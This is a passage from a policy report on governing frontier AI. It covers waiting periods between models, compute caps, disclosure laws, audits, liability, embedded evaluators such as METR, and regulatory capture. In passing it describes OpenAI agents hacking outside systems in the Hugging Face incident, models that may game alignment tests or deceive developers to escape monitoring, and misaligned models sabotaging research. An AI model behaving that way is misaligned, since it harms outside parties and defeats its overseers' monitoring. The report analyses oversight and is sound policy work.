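But research would not stop during the wait, because the company could keep using its previous model. In the example, research with that model is 80% as fast as with the new one, so 60 days of work achieve what the new model would have achieved in 48. Each wait then delays the company by about 12 days instead of 60. On that assumption, the company finishes its tenth model only about three months later than with no rule, and less than four weeks later under the 14-day version. The delay grows with the gap between models. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would delay the company by 30 days.

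Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gets similar figures from a far more detailed model. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a wait of 60 to 90 days delays full automation of AI research by about 2 months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively. The six-week training delay adds only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, although Lifland suspects that his model slightly underestimates this effect. All these figures are medians from very wide distributions.

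His estimates for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many steps, each too small to count as significant. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each new model with the last one that completed the waiting period.

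### OpenAI's parallel position

OpenAI moved in the same direction that autumn. In early September it was asking for someone to slow the race (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). A few days later Altman wrote that pacing does not mean stopping and that his company would not wait for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). He backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and warned against both losing control of powerful systems and concentrating them in a few hands (Kanchwala, *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*).

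On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman. They consider it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but they propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They would also require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, a requirement that closely resembles Amodei's fifth principle.

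Amodei's waiting period restricts how quickly one model may help to build the next, but it would never stop a company willing to wait. OpenAI's limit on superintelligence caps the level a model may reach, so even a slow developer would have to stop there until somebody raised the limit. Altman expects it to rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human capabilities grow (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

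The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a standard for judging progress. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it does not directly measure whether a model can break into computers or conduct research. Downes's verdict is a little too harsh, because a limit that can rise is still binding until someone raises it, and a regulator might hold it in place for years. He would be right if OpenAI raised its own limit whenever it felt confident.

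### Input limits, speed limits and safety gates

On 18 November, less than two weeks before Amodei proposed his waiting period, Leicht complained that nobody knew what pacing meant. This let opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they did not want, and let supporters promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver. He feared that unless someone worked out the details in advance, politicians would eventually resort to a blunt measure, such as shutting down a lab or two. He distinguishes three kinds of pacing: input limits, which give AI development fewer resources; speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time; and safety gates, which companies must pass before going further. He thinks sustainable pacing would use all three in sequence.

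The AI Futures Project had published four options for American companies in August, and they fit fairly well into Leicht's scheme. Two are input limits. The simplest is a temporary pause, enforced by making companies spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers. The companies could still earn money but would have no compute for training. The group regards this as a stopgap.

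Its second option would divide the compute. At least 70% might go to serving customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research because many projects mix the two. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to improve its products would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data, because otherwise the compute used to serve customers might still help train the next model.

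In November, two members of the group developed this approach further in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). They want companies to log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and disclose the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In their sample disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, their term for runaway self-improvement, by a year. They admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely. Leicht finds input limits easy to measure and agree on, but also fairly easy to game.

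The group's third option comes closest to a speed limit. Companies could use AI in their research only if the model had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This is Amodei's waiting period made three or more times as long. In the worked example, where research continues using older models, a nine-month rule would delay the tenth generation by about ten months, compared with three for the 60-day wait. It would also delay the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own aims. The public would probably be able to use each model before the company used it in research, which would give outsiders time to notice its faults.

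The fourth option is a safety gate. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much existential risk a company's work creates, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of catastrophe would reach about 40% within a year and a half. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But the group assumes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, and thinks 40% may be the best the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

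In principle, a good safety gate is better than a cap on compute, because it would slow companies when the danger is greatest and reward them for choosing safer methods. But nobody can yet measure the risk well, companies would press the assessors for favourable results, and a hostile government could use a subjective judgement to punish a firm it disliked. A cap on compute treats every company alike, and breaches are easier to prove. In August the AI Futures Project called the risk threshold its best guess at the ideal system. By December Lifland was arguing for caps on compute over Amodei's capability thresholds, at least for now. Because risk assessment is so immature, a cap on compute seems the sounder choice for a first law, provided that auditors can see how companies use their chips.

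### Too weak for the people who want a halt

Häggström was almost speechless at the 14-day wait. He assumes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and the capability level that worries him, which he considers optimistic. The waits would then total 84 days, during which the company would work with older models.

Lifland supports waiting periods, but he thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligence. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

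The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes two beliefs behind Amodei's plan: that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic can draw other companies into a "race to the top" by setting a good example. He says Amodei asserts the first more than he argues for it. On the second, he argues that even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate, so rivals who copied them would still be unsafe, and that Anthropic's progress encourages those rivals to race towards superintelligence.

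Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days only as a starting point and would let an agency extend it, which partly answers the critics. Lifland agrees that even the 14-day version is useful practice. The critics are persuasive that the present waiting periods are too short, since they provide only weeks or a few months. Their case against waiting periods in general is weaker, because a nine-month one would do much more. But no American waiting period can provide the many years that Lifland thinks necessary unless China slows down too. Amodei's domestic plan makes sense only if he is right that a year or two of extra safety work would greatly reduce the danger.

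### The case against any slowing, and an accelerationist reply

Others see no need to slow down at all, partly because they doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* finds the evidence of progress less clear for research taste, the ability to choose promising questions, although models are improving there too. Leicht reports that David Sacks is sceptical of recursive self-improvement and would rather see companies put more compute into products. In practice, that advice is close to an input limit.

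A waiting period should bother such sceptics less than other rules would. If a new model is no better at research than the old one, the company loses nothing by waiting to use it. The AI Futures Project makes this argument for its nine-month rule, which would have large effects only if progress became very fast. The argument is less persuasive to someone who expects AI to speed up research greatly and safely, since they would see every delay as postponing cures and prosperity. But a wait of several months can be better than none even in Bostrom's model, which counts the deaths that delay causes.

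The other common objection is that China would not wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads in raw capabilities by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn much from American models and methods. If China came close, American companies could speed up again. The group also says these companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, so a faster race might only give China better models to steal. The one-year estimate is uncertain, but even if it is right, the United States could slow down alone only briefly.

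Some AI enthusiasts have their own reasons to want pacing. Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the argument with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". He adapts it from a maxim in military training, where people who rush a drill lose more time to mistakes than they save. In AI, the mistake could be an accident that sets the whole field back.

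Leicht describes how that might happen. The worst outcome for a techno-optimist is a political crackdown in which the government nearly nationalises the industry or decides who may build and use AI. He thinks this is most likely if progress is so fast that politicians panic, and that a modest speed limit could slow the industry enough to avoid it. This is a political forecast, and a speed limit might just as easily get governments used to tighter control. But the government has already shown it will act abruptly. The Commerce Department issued its June order against Anthropic's newest models late on a Friday afternoon, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the national-security concerns behind it as undefined.

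## Continuing under rules: disclosure, audit, liability and defence

The Commerce Department issued its June order without any law written for frontier AI. According to a blueprint for federal AI law by ARI, an American advocacy group, the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. Governed acceleration would replace such improvised decisions with published rules. Companies would keep developing frontier AI rapidly but have binding duties to disclose risks, submit to tests, pay for harm or strengthen society's defences. Few people who hold this position call it governed acceleration.

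Unlike pacing, governed acceleration sets no limit on how fast capabilities may grow, so a company that passed every test could release a much better model each month. It differs from unregulated acceleration in giving the authorities some way to punish or stop a company that ignores the rules. The distinction from a pause is less clear, because several versions of governed acceleration let the government block a dangerous model, though other development continues.

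Amodei took roughly this position earlier in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted outsiders to test frontier models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration has aircraft tested, and the government to be able to block the release of models that failed. He didn't propose a speed limit then, but by September he wanted one as well, so his present plan combines governed acceleration with pacing.

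### Benefits, manageable risks and enforceable rules

The case for governed acceleration has three premises: the benefits of AI are so large that delaying them would cause deaths, people can keep the risks low while they build it, and governments can enforce rules on companies that keep developing it.

Amodei supports the first premise by arguing that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But how many lives a delay would lose depends on the slowest step between a new model and a patient. Drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through American or European approval. Amodei expects AI to overwhelm that system unless regulators reform it, so he wants them to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. If approval is the bottleneck, training models faster would lengthen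 the queue without curing anyone sooner. The first premise therefore supports that reform at least as strongly as it supports rapid frontier training.

On the second premise, Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

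It is hard to know when the risk is low enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to game those tests. A company that cannot measure a risk can still reduce it, but will struggle to prove to a regulator that it has reduced it enough.

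The third premise is plausible because there are few leading firms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, few enough for one agency to examine them all. The main obstacle is that legislatures are slow, and a law that takes years to pass may regulate systems that no longer matter. Amodei compares legislatures to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

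One remedy is for the legislature to set up the regulatory system once and leave technical standards to people who can change them quickly, without a new statute. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents, as well as regulatory markets. In a regulatory market, the government licenses private bodies to examine companies and inspects the examiners' work.

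### Disclosure and incident reports

Disclosure rules came first because they required the least foresight. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the most important ones. Companies could at least publish their safety procedures and report accidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summed up its approach as "trust but verify" and endorsed no particular bill. California passed SB 53 a few months later, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. The European Union's AI Act already set duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for those presumed to carry systemic risk.

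| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁵ operations |
| Annual revenue, for the main duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | No minimum |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework; register with the state | Test models, reduce systemic risks and secure the models against theft |
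| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code of practice |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

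The European rules reach smaller developers because their computing threshold is a tenth of the American one and they have no revenue minimum. American legislators added the revenue minimum to spare small companies, though Lawfare reports that startups doubt it works. The fines differ even more. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

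The Hugging Face incident can be used to test the reporting deadlines in these laws, although New York's was not yet in force. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. If the rules had all covered the incident, New York would have required a report by 23 July, the European code by 25 July (it allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach) and California by 4 August. But each deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and the agents had finished at least a week before OpenAI knew, so better monitoring would have helped more than a shorter deadline.

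It is also doubtful whether the laws would have covered the attack. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market, and the main model involved was never meant for release. In California, most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued either way about whether the attack met those conditions.

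California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic took this threshold for its draft federal bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that such thresholds were always too high and cites the Hugging Face incident as evidence. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, conceded that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. The incident supports Mowshowitz's view, because a reporting law should collect near misses as well as disasters so that investigators can learn from them before anyone dies.

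### Audits and the power to block a model

Disclosure laws depend largely on companies describing themselves honestly. Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside check. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028. If AI keeps progressing at its recent pace, the first systems audited may be quite different from those the legislators had in mind.

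An audit can check whether a company did what it promised, but a company with weak promises can pass. Testing the model itself addresses this more directly. Amodei would have a qualified third party test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the frontier-oversight core of a 269-page draft published seven weeks earlier. The bill's full name refers to independent evaluation and reporting.

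Proposals differ most on what happens after a model fails an evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it. If the evaluators miss their deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would provide little protection.

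Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model, citing an independent evaluator's assessment. Cimino wants courts to apply a meaningful standard because officials could abuse the power to halt a model. Mowshowitz wants the government to take the model down first and argue in court afterwards. He points out that it already does this, but in an improvised way that has damaged American technology's reputation for reliability. Suspending first is better when the harm might be irreversible. A wrongly suspended company loses some revenue, but nobody can recall a model that has escaped its developer's control. Cimino's worry is still reasonable, because a hostile official could use repeated suspensions to punish a company. Making suspensions lapse within days unless a court confirms them would largely meet both concerns.

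Amodei's November principles go further than the draft. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could also block a model's training and its use inside the company, subject to a well-defined administrative process. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. This would close the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed in rules about release. It is uncertain whether this will become law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass.

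### Liability for harm

Instead of telling companies in advance what to do, a government can make them pay when they cause harm. Under fault-based liability, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the damage. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. American judges sometimes assess reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A party is at fault if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

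B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the reduction in the probability of an accident and L the loss if the accident happens. Suppose extra testing costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point. The testing prevents an expected loss of $50 million, so a company that skipped it would be at fault.

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal bill, declares that duties of reasonable care suit AI better than static regulations or licences. An advantage of such duties is that the standard of care rises without a vote in Congress as precautions become cheaper or dangers clearer. But they work badly for the largest risks. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so losses beyond that point give it no further reason to take care. Courts also act after the harm has occurred. Judges would face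 Cotra's problem too, since they cannot easily decide how much care was reasonable when experts have no settled way to estimate P.

Companies often ask that following the safety rules protect them from lawsuits, which is called a safe harbour. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a framework's other obligations. Amodei's list of regulatory proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential* does not include liability, but his experience with Anthropic's own safety policy provides a good argument against a safe harbour. He warns that if a company fixes its list of requirements in advance, it can spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that matter little, while some of the biggest risks are left out. A company that gained immunity by completing such a list would have no financial reason to address the missing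 risks. Cimino says that Anthropic's draft bill would preserve state common law on liability and that its risk threshold would not absolve companies.

Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* draws the opposite lesson from older technologies that modern life depends on, such as railways and electricity. The United States set federal standards for these industries and removed or severely limited providers' liability when other people misused their products. An electricity company would hardly survive if it were liable for every crime committed with electric light. But as the essay acknowledges, many of these companies remain liable for their own misconduct. The precedent therefore supports some protection for an AI company whose customer builds a weapon, but none for an event like the Hugging Face attack, which involved no customer.

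### Defence first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would put less weight on supervising AI companies and more on making the world harder to harm. He named this approach "d/acc" in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that make protection easier than attack. Air filtration, vaccines and early detection of outbreaks would help protect against pandemics, and software that its makers can prove secure would help protect against hackers. He also favours resilient physical infrastructure and tools that help people judge disputed claims.

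Buterin chose d/acc partly because of its effect on power. People who can protect themselves have less need of a strong authority, so d/acc is meant to provide some safety without giving a company or a world government control of AI. The approach is compatible with rules, and in a follow-up essay of January 2025 Buterin supported liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI. If that proved too weak, he would accept a worldwide "soft pause" that cut the available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

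Defence works better against some dangers than others. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them if the company gets it before attackers do, and Amodei counts such systems among the best tools for defence. He is less hopeful about biology, where he thinks attackers have a strong advantage. Protective equipment such as air filters would also take years to fit in millions of buildings, while leading firms release new models every few months. Better defences would limit the damage that misaligned agents can do, but would not correct the misalignment itself.

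Legislators can still turn part of the idea into legal duties for the leading firms. Amodei would require these firms to protect their models' parameters from theft, hire people to test their systems for weaknesses by attacking them, and work with the government against major threats.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has much of the content of governed acceleration but none of its legal force. The six company leaders who signed it with Trump in September were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

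1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that broke it would face no new penalty. The accord says that laws might eventually follow.

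OpenAI's conduct shows the accord's weakness. According to Basu, the *New York Times* revealed on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A second internal team would have made little difference if executives ignored it too. The outside evaluator and the board committee might have done more, but the company decides what the evaluator sees. Amodei signed the accord but wrote two months later that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. The accord did make outside evaluation a shared expectation, and Anthropic cited the accord when announcing its own evaluators.

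### What embedded evaluators may do

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Under Amodei's September proposal, a team of them would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how well aligned its models are. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, which an auditor who visits once a year could hardly do.

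Anthropic began the arrangement with METR in October. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), they may publish their conclusions without a company veto, but Anthropic may require them to remove certain sensitive details. METR may disclose that Anthropic required removals and whether the findings depended on the removed material.

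Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. It also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. The two main evaluators, METR and Accenture, have different financial ties to AI companies. METR is funded by donations and, at least through 2025, took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they gave it free access to models. Accenture is a commercial firm that announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses, so it has a stake in Claude's success even if it owns no shares.

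No law obliges Anthropic to keep any of the evaluators it invited. It can ask them to leave, though that would bring bad publicity.

### Karpf's objection

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, because government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects that, without such authority, evaluators and AI companies would have a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed in 2001.

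He also asks who pays the evaluators. Anthropic has advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much for the same skills, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, which gives them a reason not to offend the company while they examine it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds a concern about personal ties. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, which generally bar people from auditing anyone they have lived with or dated. He also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can revoke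 whatever authority METR has.

The comparison with Enron is partly unfair. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, and METR has no comparable income to lose. Anthropic's evaluators may also publish without its approval. But neither point addresses the problem of evaluators going to work for companies they have examined. METR could require its staff to wait a year or two before doing so, but this would make it even harder to recruit experts whom AI companies want to hire.

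Amodei's November proposal answers the point about state authority in principle, since a federal law would force every frontier company to admit evaluators. Much would still depend on who chooses the evaluators. Mowshowitz worries that one picked by the company might be the government's only source of information inside it. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, avoids this problem by employing its own examiners and charging the banks for them. An AI regulator could do the same. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment of so few labs could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. However, the regulator would have to pay far more than usual government salaries to keep Karpf's revolving door from reappearing within government.

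### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's published work provides some evidence about whether an evaluator with these ties will criticise the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, used eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Among other things, Anthropic considers hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment very unlikely and expects safeguards to limit much of the harm from other kinds.

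In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

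The agreement on low risk is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, the risk will grow as they improve, unless alignment and safeguards improve too. Neither METR nor Anthropic could establish that the models were aligned. METR criticised Anthropic even though Anthropic had the right to veto publication, which counts against the suspicion that METR would simply endorse its host. Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback led to only minor changes.

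But the October review did not test embedded evaluation. The reviewers had agreed to the work before the new arrangement began, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusion, but could not search the company for evidence the report had left out.

In November METR published two studies based on much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risks had been low in July. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, a conclusion that a company has commercial reasons not to reach about its own models.

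Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Readers had to take much of METR's judgement in November on trust, although METR had seen far more than in October, when it saw little and Anthropic redacted nothing. Cotra warns that nobody can develop safety standards from such opaque judgements. Amodei's November principles would let companies send sensitive details to regulators as well as evaluators. A regulator with the unredacted evidence could check METR's reasoning without helping Anthropic's competitors.

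## Regulatory capture and how to recognise it

A regulator that depends on AI companies for evidence, and competes with them for staff, may gradually come to serve them. Economists and political scientists speak of regulatory capture when an industry, by its own action, turns regulation from the public interest to its own. In the dispute over frontier AI, people use the term much more loosely, often for any rule that a large company supports, and in that sense the charge is easy to make and almost impossible to refute.

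### From Stigler to a stricter test

George Stigler's classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can pay firms subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Because only a few firms share these gains, each has good reason to organise and pay for political support, while the cost is spread across millions of customers who each lose too little to organise against it.

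American airlines were one of his examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled their routes and fares, never approved a new major long-distance airline, or "trunk carrier", in 40 years (The Alpena News, *Against AI regulatory capture*, 2026).

A firm can benefit from a rule without having captured anyone, so Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture should provide three things:

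1. an account of the public interest, open to challenge, by which to judge the rule;
2. evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted in ways that could plausibly have caused it.

Airline regulation fits this test well. Carriers that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control and charged roughly half as much on comparable routes, so the restrictions cost passengers money. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from would-be carriers and granted none. Established airlines opposed the newcomers, and most later fought deregulation.

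Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where a rule does more good than harm but less good than it should. Critics of AI rules often overlook this distinction. Even if they show that Anthropic influenced a law, they still have to show that the law is worse than having none.

Other definitions are broader. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who counts as capture any process through which special interests affect state intervention, which covers nearly all successful lobbying. Groups outside the regulated industry can also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, who could all press an AI regulator to protect them. It adds that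 capture can happen without corruption, because officials who know little about a fast-moving technology ask people who understand it for advice, and most of them work for the companies.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and ordinary lobbying

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described a common kind of alliance, using the example of American states that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because legal shops had to close one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers could offer them money.

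Yandle's story explains how a rule can win support, but it does not show whether the rule is good. Someone who thinks Sunday drinking does great harm can favour the ban while knowing that bootleggers like it too. In AI policy, researchers who fear a catastrophe resemble the Baptists, and a leading firm that wants fewer competitors would be a bootlegger. Both motives can exist within one company, or even one executive.

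| Situation | Does the public lose? | Did the firms seek and cause the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lobbying | Not necessarily | They sought a policy but may not have obtained it, and it may be a good one |
| A rule that happens to help incumbents | Not necessarily | No |
| Bootleggers and Baptists | It depends on the rule | In part, since others wanted the rule for their own reasons |
| Capture that excludes rivals | Yes, through higher prices and less choice | Yes |
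| Capture that weakens or prevents rules | Yes, through less protection | Yes |

The two kinds of capture need opposite remedies. Legislators should remove rules that firms are using to exclude rivals, or exempt small companies from them, and should strengthen rules that firms have weakened. A large company can also attempt both kinds of capture at once, by supporting a licence that newcomers cannot afford and asking for protection from lawsuits once it holds one.

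Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that "capture" is the wrong word for AI because big business created the regulations and already controls them. He has a point about timing, since the airlines had to win over an existing board, whereas AI companies are helping to design a regulator that does not exist yet. But the same three questions apply to draft laws and agency decisions, and Carpenter and Moss meant their test to cover both.

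### Seventeen experts on the industry's influence

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) is the best-known empirical study of capture in AI policy, though it now describes an earlier period of AI policy. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande asked 17 experts on American AI policy what capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy and how they did it.

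| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to prestigious companies and people | 7 |
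| Media capture | Shaping news coverage | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules, no rules, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. They were less concerned about rules that exclude rivals, which dominate the current argument. The counts show how many experts thought of each channel of influence, but don't measure how strongly it affects any law. The seventeen experts all follow AI policy closely, so they could also share blind spots.

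More recent work adds arguments and cases but no comparable measurement of influence across the industry. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how public comments bring evidence to regulators, cites Wei and colleagues and two other relevant works. In the older of the two, Jason and Susan Yackee examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. In the other, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025 that AI companies can use real safety tests and benchmarks to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls, which would be the weakening kind of capture.

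There are newer signs of the kind of capture that excludes competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that the two rivals were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Both firms sell access to closed models and stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. The report establishes that the firms acted and had a motive, but not that the public would lose. Closer scrutiny could protect the public, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its parameters are public.

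### Altman's call for licences

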